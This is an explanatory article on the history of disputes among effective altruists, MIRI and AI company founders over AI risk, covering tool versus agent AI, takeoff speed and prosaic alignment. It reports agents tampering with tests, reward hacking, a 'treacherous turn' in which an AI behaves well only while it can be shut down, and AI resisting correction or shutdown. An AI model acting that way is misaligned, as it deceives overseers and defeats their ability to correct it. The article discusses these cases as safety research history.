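# Effective altruists, MIRI and the founders of AI companies: disagreement, money and influence

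## Who are the effective altruists, MIRI and the AI company founders in this story?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that AI much more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Effective altruists came to share much of that worry, but many rejected MIRI's account of how the danger would arise and what to do about it. People with close ties to the movement helped to build OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and founded its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

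In a mid-2026 comment on the website LessWrong, Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, wrote that effective altruists were distinctive in this history mostly as people who "significantly disagreed with MIRI" while still doing a lot of "interpretive labor" and having "power, wealth, and ambition". Interpretive labour is the work of understanding someone else's position and restating it so that others can judge or use it. Taylor was responding to the first part of *What just happened?*, a retrospective of AI alignment research by Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. She added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other AI leaders had pushed the technology forward and had in some ways benefited from the alignment community's recruits, funding and story about AI.

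Taylor worked at MIRI but is not a partisan of it. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops for the same community), she wrote that she had been a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and that fear had kept her from publishing much about it. She also does not object to more capable AI as such. Her 2026 comment set aside whether the leaders of alignment research had done net harm by their own standards and discussed possible causes of what happened. It is a remark in a comment thread and is best read as a hypothesis.

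### The four parts of the claim

Taylor's account has four parts: disagreement, interpretation, resources and effect. They need different kinds of evidence.

Disagreement is the easiest to check, because prominent effective altruists published their objections to MIRI at length. Checking interpretation requires a close comparison of MIRI's arguments with the versions that effective altruists wrote for academics, donors and engineers, to see which parts remained. Resources can be traced through grants, board seats, shareholdings and job changes.

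The effect on the AI companies is much harder to establish, because it depends on how fast and how carefully OpenAI or Anthropic would have moved without these people and their money. People can agree on all the dates and sums and still disagree about that.

Other writers have made the charge about effect far more bluntly than Taylor. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement was driving the research agenda in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias in AI systems at Google until 2020, belongs to neither camp. In November 2026, Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

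Trump administration officials make nearly the opposite complaint, attacking effective altruists for spreading fear of AI. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, connects these attacks with the administration's wish to avoid regulation. In September 2026, the Department of War posted, "Americanism, not effective altruism." Both complaints could be true, since some people in the movement build AI systems while others lobby for limits on them.

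### The groups and how they overlap

MIRI is the oldest of the organisations. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and at that time he wanted to speed up AI development. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him from around 1998 calling for humanity to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own, "as fast as possible". By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it sold the conference after the last one and took its present name.

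The rationalist community formed between 2006 and 2009, largely around Yudkowsky's writing, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. Its members wanted to think clearly and correct for cognitive biases. In the 2010s, people on LessWrong took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously before most others did. AGI is, roughly, AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a human can. Future company founders were among LessWrong's readers. Justen mentions a report that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, organised a LessWrong reading group while he worked at the payments company Stripe.

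Forlini traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it as combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason" to help others (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). The name covers both this philosophy and the network of people who try to live by it. They are mostly young, male and left-leaning. In a 2024 survey of the movement, the average age was 32.4 and about 70% placed themselves on the left.

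Effective altruism's first cause was extreme poverty, which remains a central one. The movement came to AI through an argument about future people. If people who do not yet exist matter morally, human extinction would cut lives short and also prevent all the good lives that might have followed, so even a small reduction in its chance would be worth a great deal. By 2019, Justen writes, leading thinkers in the movement regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the next century. Rationalist ideas had influenced them, but a donor who started from poverty relief and expected value could take up AI risk without accepting Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence.

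Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater, started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, before Giving What We Can was founded. That date appears in 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a history of Anthropic's origins on a Chinese business site. The article is openly hostile and likens the rationalists to a cult, so its chronology is more useful than its interpretation.

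Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna set up the foundation Good Ventures to give away their fortune. According to an online profile, *Dustin Moskovitz*, Good Ventures and GiveWell formed the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it became independent in 2017. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official area of grantmaking in 2016 and, by Justen's count, has since directed more than $530 million to it, far more than MIRI ever had.

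Some of this wealth also reaches the people who explain the dispute to the public. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) discloses that a foundation whose major funder was an early investor in Anthropic pays for part of Vox's Future Perfect section. These ties don't show that the reporting is wrong, but they make it harder to find an informed account from someone with no connection to the money.

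The groups share members. One person can be both a rationalist and an effective altruist, or move between organisations that disagree. Luke Muehlhauser directed MIRI from 2011 to 2015, later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. This overlap did not settle the groups' disagreements. Justen describes "open wounds" between Yudkowsky's camp and Open Philanthropy's, especially over Anthropic. Many around Yudkowsky see it as one more company advancing a dangerous technology, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as the careful competitor that the field needs.

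### Alignment and capabilities

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as writing software or planning a long task. The word also covers research that extends those abilities. A system can be capable but badly aligned, like an AI agent that passes a programming test by tampering with the scoring.

Many alignment researchers had a plan that depended on this distinction. They wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities, so that people would know how to control powerful systems by the time such systems existed. Ngo doubts that the plan guided MIRI much, whose researchers were trying to clear up basic confusions about intelligent agents and discouraged drawing direct links between their work and applications. He thinks the plan became important as effective altruists entered the field and began to justify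 research by its expected consequences.

In practice, alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example. People compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. The model then follows instructions better, which is progress in alignment. It also becomes a better product, which attracts customers and investment that pay for more capable models. Ngo concludes that the distinction between the two kinds of research "lost most of its meaning" over the decade. That is a strong reading, and it does not follow from RLHF alone, since a method can advance both alignment and capabilities but advance one much more than the other.

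*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) informally described early 2026 as a time when capabilities were growing exponentially and more capable models were better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### The people

It is not always clear who in this story counts as an effective altruist. Journalists use the label more often than the people themselves do, and some of those people have moved away from the movement over time. Ord and MacAskill founded the movement and are effective altruists on any definition. The main figures in the dealings with AI companies fit the label to varying degrees.

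Karnofsky has the closest ties to effective altruism. Vox calls him one of its creators. He co-founded GiveWell, led Open Philanthropy for years, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety.

Paul Christiano belonged to both intellectual worlds. He posted on LessWrong from 2010 and wrote papers in MIRI's line of theory before developing a rival approach. He was one of the main developers of RLHF, worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

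Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela were close to effective altruism well before they founded Anthropic. As a physics student at Princeton, Dario read GiveWell's blog, and according to 虎嗅网 he gave $10,000 through the organisation in 2009 for medical charity in Africa. Both siblings worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Vox describes Anthropic's leaders as "deeply enmeshed" in effective altruism in the mid-2010s. Daniela told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with effective altruism's terminology and thought it a bit outdated.

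Moskovitz supplied most of the money. Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a short official biography, names him and Tuna as the organisation's main funders. On the movement's forum, he has written as a funder who can decide what he pays for but cannot set the community's norms. He also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came to the subject through Yudkowsky's circle and gave money to Yudkowsky's work. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, so wealth and ties to the companies were not confined to Open Philanthropy's side.

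Yudkowsky is a rationalist whom Vox calls "EA-adjacent". Effective altruists read him and some funded his institute, but he did not take his programme from them. He now wants AI development shut down.

Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI. He was neither an effective altruist nor a rationalist, and Vox reports that he has signalled sympathy for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible with little government interference.

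### Dates

- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI.
- 2007: Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell.
- 2009: LessWrong opens. Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can.
- 2010: Yudkowsky introduces two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who soon backs the company.
- 2011: Moskovitz and Tuna found Good Ventures.
- 2012: Karnofsky publishes a long critique of the Singularity Institute.
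- 2013: The institute becomes MIRI.
- 2015: Altman, Elon Musk and others launch OpenAI. Open Philanthropy makes its first grant for AI safety.
- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes its first grant to MIRI.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky takes a seat on its board.
- 2020–2021: The Amodeis and several colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, collapses.
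- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- January 2025: Karnofsky joins Anthropic.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- Mid-2026: Ngo begins his retrospective, and Taylor replies to it.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares start trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Shultz notes that the listing has made billionaires and multimillionaires of a number of effective altruists on its staff.

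## What did effective altruists and MIRI disagree about?

On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, spoke by phone with Tallinn, a MIRI donor, about whether MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, did useful work. Dario Amodei joined the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) continued the discussion by email until late June and then published the exchange.

Effective altruists and MIRI disagreed less about the danger of AGI than about whether anyone could usefully prepare for it so early. Tallinn saw at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find that unreasonable. Tallinn compared the situation to a terminal illness, in which the patient looks for a cure whatever the odds, and to defusing a bomb. MIRI's research seemed to Karnofsky like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Amodei doubted the bomb comparison. He said there might be no bomb,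 or it might look so unlike what people expected that their attempts to defuse it would set it off.

### Tool AI and Google Maps

MIRI's researchers usually pictured a future AGI as an agent that tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that scores each possible state of the world. If the rule leaves out something people value, a powerful agent will sacrifice that thing for a higher score. MIRI therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose utility function fits human values, before anyone built an AGI.

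Karnofsky thought that this picture left out the way most software works. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. It does not drive the car. He sketched an AGI on the same lines in a few lines of code. The program would interpret the user's request, predict the outcome of each available action from a fixed set of data, score the outcomes and report the winner. In symbols, it would compute

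*a\** = argmax over *a* of *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*))

where *D* is the data, *f* predicts what action *a* would lead to, and *U* scores that outcome for the user. An agent could run exactly the same calculation. The difference is in the next step: an agent carries out *a\**, while a tool displays it and stops.

Tallinn replied that the last step offers little protection, because anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and performs it. Karnofsky granted that this would probably work, but he thought that connecting Google Maps to a car in this way was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He also agreed that a tool this powerful would be enormously dangerous if greedy people had it, since they could use it to learn how to take over the world. But he argued that a theory of Friendly AI would do nothing about that danger.

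By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky had identified where they disagreed. Tallinn argued that MIRI's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was a tool, it had no side effects, and nobody could use it to build an agent. He put the chance of all three at under 10%, and probably under 1%. Karnofsky thought tools were the natural default, and that it was even more likely that specialised AI would make MIRI's research obsolete before any AGI appeared.

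### The critique of May 2012

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Amodei and Tuna were among those who commented on his draft. Karnofsky made three numbered objections to the institute's argument.

1. **A "Friendly" AGI would still be extremely dangerous.** Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument for the safety of its design and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if someone then switched the machine on. The proof could contain a mistake, or prove the wrong thing, or the machine's model of the world could be faulty. Cryptographers still find such errors after decades of work on proofs of security. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one allowed no experiment before the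 launch.

2. **The institute neglected the difference between tools and agents.** A tool AGI would let people examine its reasoning and test ideas safely, and might even solve the problem of Friendly AI for them. By preparing to launch an agent, the institute was promoting the more dangerous design. Some of its supporters had told Karnofsky that competition would drive people to build agents anyway. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore Friendliness theory, so the remedy for that risk was security.

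3. **The institute's scenario required many things to go a particular way.** It depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised AI improved steadily instead, it would change the world, and people's understanding of AI, before the theory was needed. Karnofsky gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

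He set aside more familiar doubts, such as whether AGI was near and whether it would be powerful enough to defeat humanity. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been the only problems.

The second half of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements, and noted that the two best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with the institute's main claims. Its staff appeared to believe that they were unusually rational but had few achievements to show for it. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 thieves had taken $118,803 from the organisation, 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year.

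### A small chance of a huge payoff

Many supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much because, if the future of humanity was at stake, even a tiny chance of success made the institute the best charity in the world. He called this argument a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a benefit large enough to outweigh your doubt.

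Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, he had said that if he trusted the numbers, he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which would save one life on average. He had no such numbers for the institute. He could not put its chance of success above any threshold, and thought people lack the precision to assign vague stories a low enough probability.

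Nick Beckstead, who later worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, replied with the example of voting. A voter in an American swing state may have a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting a mugging. If a donor had the same chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, that would reduce the risk by one in a billion on average. This was worth about seven lives in a world of seven billion people, before counting future generations. The reply works if a donor can defend a figure like one in 10 million, but Karnofsky had complained that donors couldn't.

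He agreed with the institute's leaders on this point. Yudkowsky had also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities, and Muehlhauser said that the institute claimed a substantial probability of a large impact.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June 2012. He denied that a tool would be simple or safe by default, though he did not rule out that it could be the best design.

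Karnofsky's code checked every possible action. Real problems have far too many for that, so a powerful tool would need clever ways of searching, and would have to invent new ones. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where it took about 30 years of mathematics and computing to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. Unlike a program that looks up a route, a machine that planned better than humanity would have to do this kind of research and write its own programs.

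Reporting the answer is also difficult. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer. The user asks why, and no human can follow the answer. The designers might then tell the tool to favour plans whose outcomes people can understand and predict. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool tells the patient that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost, just as the tool predicted. Friendly AI researchers were trying to develop the skill of finding such flaws, so a tool project would need these researchers too.

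He also disputed that tools were the obvious default. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far too fast for anyone to approve them. On the first objection, he conceded that a proof could not guarantee safety and that most goals that could be proved stable would still lead an AI to kill everyone. But he asked how Karnofsky could know that careful people would fail nine times in ten.

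Muehlhauser replied to the rest in July. He accepted most of the criticism of the organisation and admitted that its arguments were often vague. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he had already listed what the organisation lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan and a working donor database. The remedies were in basic manuals for nonprofits. Although he headed an institute that promoted rationality, he wrote that the main obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

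He conceded much less about AI. He argued that the case for concern did not depend on a sudden takeoff, because machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do what people wanted, and research could improve the odds. He also thought competition made tools an unstable solution, since even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh could still build an agent.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser showed that a tool could be dangerous and that someone might turn it into an agent, but they did not show that an AGI had to be an agent from the start, which was the assumption Karnofsky had attacked. They also did not rebut his worry about launching an untested design, because Yudkowsky largely shared it.

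### The strategy conversation of 2013

The two sides met in person on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Karnofsky brought Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. The following January, MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky rewrote the descriptions of several of his own positions.

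| Question | Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can statistical methods make an AI reliable? | Steinhardt: yes, they can be very robust. | Good behaviour in the past is not enough. The AI's goals must be transparent. |
| Might an AI that aims for smiles fill the universe with smiling faces? | Steinhardt and Amodei: this kind of failure is implausible. | This kind of failure is a serious worry. |
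| Can people build a system that only answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei: fairly plausible. | It is really hard. |
| Can people inspect such a system's internal state? | Steinhardt and Amodei: it should not be too hard. | Programs are often opaque at first and become partly transparent later. |
| When should researchers tackle the hardest problems? | Karnofsky: later, with better AI tools to help. | By then there may be too little time. |
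| Will people rally behind safety? | Karnofsky and Amodei: fairly easily. | No, it is hard to get useful action. |

The smiling faces illustrated how an AI's behaviour could change as it became more capable, even though its goal stayed the same. Suppose that programmers train an AI to make people happy and judge its success by their smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is strong enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. In the transcript published by MIRI (2014), Amodei objected that an AI clever enough to make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy, so it would be strange for it to have a goal as crude as smiles. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, but the programmers would have misunderstood its goal.

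Steinhardt then argued that to predict people well, an AI would form a concept of what they really want, along with many other concepts about them. But nothing would automatically connect that concept to the AI's actions, he said, and how to connect them was an open question. Both sides could use this distinction between having the concept and acting on it.

Amodei suggested that an AI could explain its output and people could tell it whether the steps made sense, so that it kept learning about human values from them. This loosely resembles the training from human feedback that OpenAI later used. Yudkowsky's reaction to such plans was "You're doomed, it will manipulate you", though he accepted that a cautious project might keep people involved for a time. He first wanted to know what a full solution would look like. He thought a question-answering system with no goals at all might take 50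 years longer to develop than Friendly AI.

Steinhardt also thought that MIRI explained itself badly to other researchers. According to notes that MIRI (2014) published from a January 2014 conversation between him and Muehlhauser, he would have started with the harm that poorly engineered software causes and the growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar explanation, but not everyone was excited by it.

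### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. That September, he explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and in Open Philanthropy's longer companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

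Karnofsky changed his mind most about experts. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on machine learning. Most had no such counterarguments, and had either barely thought about the subject or were afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case much like MIRI's, but more clearly. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it drew wide and often favourable attention, and a leading researcher, Stuart Russell, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. A conference in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that computer scientists had no hidden counterarguments.

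Karnofsky gave two reasons for putting less weight on the tool argument. First, he saw no AI researchers making it, though this is weak evidence because he also found that most of them had not considered the question. Second, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, also produced systems whose workings were very hard to understand. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 and thought them unlikely.

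Karnofsky's view of MIRI's people improved too. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) records a meeting that helped persuade him that they did not rely on Pascal's mugging, since they argued for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He also thought MIRI had become better run.

He kept several of his objections. He still saw some potential in tools, and still thought people should be wary of projects that get no feedback from the world. He thought many effective altruists, including those who impressed him most, gave this too little weight. He rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations must stop giving to GiveWell's top charities, and he did not say that MIRI's mathematics was the right response to the risk. He moved furthest from his third objection. He had thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and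 Unfriendly AI would turn out not to matter, but he now called the alignment problem "a real risk".

So by 2016 the main funder in effective altruism agreed with MIRI that the problem was important, and still had doubts about the solution.

### Christiano on takeoff and prosaic AI

Christiano's disagreement was different because he had taken part in MIRI's research. When Yudkowsky and Karnofsky met in October 2013, he was writing up mathematics that had begun at a MIRI workshop. He always accepted that AI could be catastrophic, but he disagreed with MIRI about how quickly the danger would arrive and what kind of research could prevent it.

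Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that people have no time to react. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where a small difference in the system produces an enormous difference in the result. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, the process fades out after about ten improvements. If the figure is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than 100 times as many improvements as the first, and the process keeps accelerating.

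Christiano doubted that AI would cross such a threshold without warning. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at AI research, someone will build one that is merely useful at it, and companies will already be making money from it and investing more. Yudkowsky pointed to the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ fairly little. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to improve the abilities that matter, so they should find the easy improvements earlier.

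In 2018 he defined a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy. World output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling would come without that earlier stage. Starting from an output of 100, the two might look like this:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 100 | 119 | 141 | 168 | 200 | 400 |
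| Fast takeoff | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 225 |

"Slow" is a misleading word for the first row, in which the economy grows by 19% a year, about six times its usual rate. AI also has a large effect sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. A slow takeoff gives people several years to study powerful but imperfect systems.

Many effective altruists moved towards this view. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who questioned the older arguments. He answered readers' questions about the interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he said he was confident that belief in sudden jumps had declined over the previous three years. This was his own impression of the community, and he had no survey to support it.

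The dispute over prosaic AI follows from the one over takeoff. In 2016 Christiano argued that people might build AGI by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, alignment researchers could start working on those methods immediately. He proposed training AI systems on human judgements and using weaker systems to help people judge the work of stronger ones.

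MIRI's researchers thought this skipped a necessary step. They wanted a theory of agency that explained what it means for a system to have a goal, to reason about itself, and to keep the same goal as it changes. Yudkowsky compared working without one to aiming a rocket at the Moon before anyone had worked out the laws of motion. Training shows how a system behaves in the situations that people test, but not what the system is aiming at or what it will do once it can escape their control.

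Christiano's central disagreement with Yudkowsky, as he described it in 2022, was over how much people could learn from experiments and failures before they faced a system able to overpower them. He agreed that they would have to get alignment right the first time they faced such a system, but thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much they could learn beforehand. Karnofsky had made much the same point in 2012, when he objected to a plan without feedback.

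### How the arguments look in late 2026

The most capable AI systems of 2026 began as something close to tools. ChatGPT answered questions, and a person decided what to do with the answers. Nobody had written a utility function for it, and it did not come from a program that rewrote its own code. Karnofsky's default described it better than MIRI's did. Yudkowsky had also overestimated how hard it would be to build a system that answers questions, at least at the level of ability reached so far. Such systems were in general use nine years after the 2013 meeting.

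Language models began as tools but became agents. Developers placed them inside programs that prompt them for the next step, carry it out, return the result and repeat, which is almost exactly the master program that Tallinn described in 2011. Developers also used reinforcement learning to train models to complete long tasks. These agents now write software, operate computers and work for hours with little supervision. Karnofsky had expected that reasonable people would not find this attractive. But customers wanted the work done, and a tool that needs a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive. As Muehlhauser predicted, competition led developers to build agents, though it took fewer than seven teams.

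Yudkowsky was also closer to the truth about transparency. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a neural network, and many models write out their reasoning, but neither fully and reliably explains why a model acted as it did.

The behavior of present models partly supports both sides of the argument about smiling faces. Models understand human values well and can easily explain why a universe full of smiling faces would not be a happy one, as Steinhardt's argument would suggest. Yet agents sometimes tamper with the tests that are supposed to measure their work, even when they can tell that this is not what the user wanted. That is a mild form of the failure that Steinhardt and Amodei found implausible. It supports Yudkowsky's point that a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, but it does not establish that a stronger system would turn on its makers.

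Takeoff is harder to judge. Abilities have grown over several years at several competing companies, with products and revenue at each stage, which is roughly what Christiano expected. But world output has not come close to doubling in four years, so neither kind of takeoff has occurred by his definition. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look fairly normal until shortly before the end, so ordinary growth does not count against him. In 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, which slightly favors Yudkowsky's forecast.

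The case for prosaic alignment has gained the most in practice. Researchers now test their ideas on real models and use AI to help with the work, much as Karnofsky proposed in 2013. The leading companies built their systems without the theory MIRI wanted. But these experiments do not settle Yudkowsky's main objection, which was about systems that people could no longer correct, because people can still correct the models being tested.

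## How did effective altruists restate MIRI's arguments, and what changed in the restating?

Effective altruists could argue with MIRI in such detail because some of them had worked hard to understand it. Taylor calls this work interpretive labour, a term from the anthropologist David Graeber. In *The Utopia of Rules* (2015), Graeber applied it to bureaucratic forms, among other things. A customer can't negotiate with a bank's form, and so has to work out what the bank wants. Elizabeth Van Nostrand then explained the idea in *Interpretive Labor* (2015), on her blog Aceso Under Glass.

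Van Nostrand used the term "interpretive labour" for work on either side of a conversation, such as a newcomer learning a field's jargon or an expert slowing down to explain it. In 2018 she added the correction that understanding sometimes closes the whole gap between two people, as with an unfamiliar accent, but sometimes a problem remains after they understand each other perfectly. Much of the quarrel between MIRI and effective altruists would remain even if they understood each other perfectly.

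Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, applied the idea to science. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) imagined *N* researchers who need to follow one another's work. Explaining their own ideas takes each researcher effort *a*, and understanding each colleague's ideas takes effort *b*, so each puts in roughly *a* + *bN*. As the field grows from 10 people to 100, the effort each researcher puts into explaining stays the same, but the effort put into understanding rises tenfold. A good explanation therefore saves far more effort than it takes. But Olah and Carter also wrote that good explanations "often involve transforming the idea", so the explained version may differ somewhat from what its author had in mind.

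People can do interpretive labour on MIRI's arguments without agreeing with them. Karnofsky's 2012 critique counts, because he had to reconstruct MIRI's case before he could attack it. Donating to MIRI does not count, nor does independent research that happens to reach a similar conclusion.

### The argument about a badly specified goal

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner asks the machine to get her far away from the building. The machine makes the building explode, which throws her body a long way.

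MIRI's argument about advanced AI starts from this kind of mistake and adds several further steps:

- Any goal that people write down will leave out some of what they value, and a powerful agent will sacrifice it.
- Almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
- If the agent is much more capable than people, it will succeed, and they will have no chance to correct the mistake.

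Once language models could follow ordinary English, some critics thought the story of the machine was no longer convincing. MIRI's staff replied that the machine's poor grasp of English had never been essential to the story, for the same reason Yudkowsky gave Amodei in 2013 about smiling faces. But they admitted that they had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, kept the whole argument and gave its parts names that others could cite. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because people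 can still shut it down, then stops once they can't.

Bostrom dropped most of MIRI's vocabulary and wrote with a good deal less confidence. He titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" and hedged many of his answers. This made the argument respectable to people who would never have read a long series of blog posts. But the argument was not much easier to test, because if an unsafe AI has reason to behave well while it is weak, its good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence that it is safe.

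Bostrom probably does not belong among the effective altruists Taylor had in mind. The writer Jessica Dai, whom Belshaw quotes in *AIs and alignment with human values*, called him a "core intellectual architect of effective altruism", and his work on the value of the far future did influence the movement. But he and Yudkowsky had moved in the same circles before the movement existed, and he agreed with MIRI on most of the points at issue here. He was more an ally with better academic standing than a critic who restated MIRI's views.

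### The cleaning robot

The arguments changed much more in June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented the subject to machine learning researchers. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of an AI system. It mentioned *Superintelligence* as an example of the "extreme scenarios" that had dominated public discussion, and argued that discussing such scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. Its main example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

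| Problem | What the robot might do | Experiment the authors proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean | An agent moves a block past vases, in a new arrangement each time, without instructions to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Agents work in simulated worlds where they can distort their own perception |
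| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone, because it can't keep asking people what they have lost | An agent learns Atari games from a few direct reward signals and the score on the screen |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Agents face toy environments where careless experiments do harm that a careful agent could predict |
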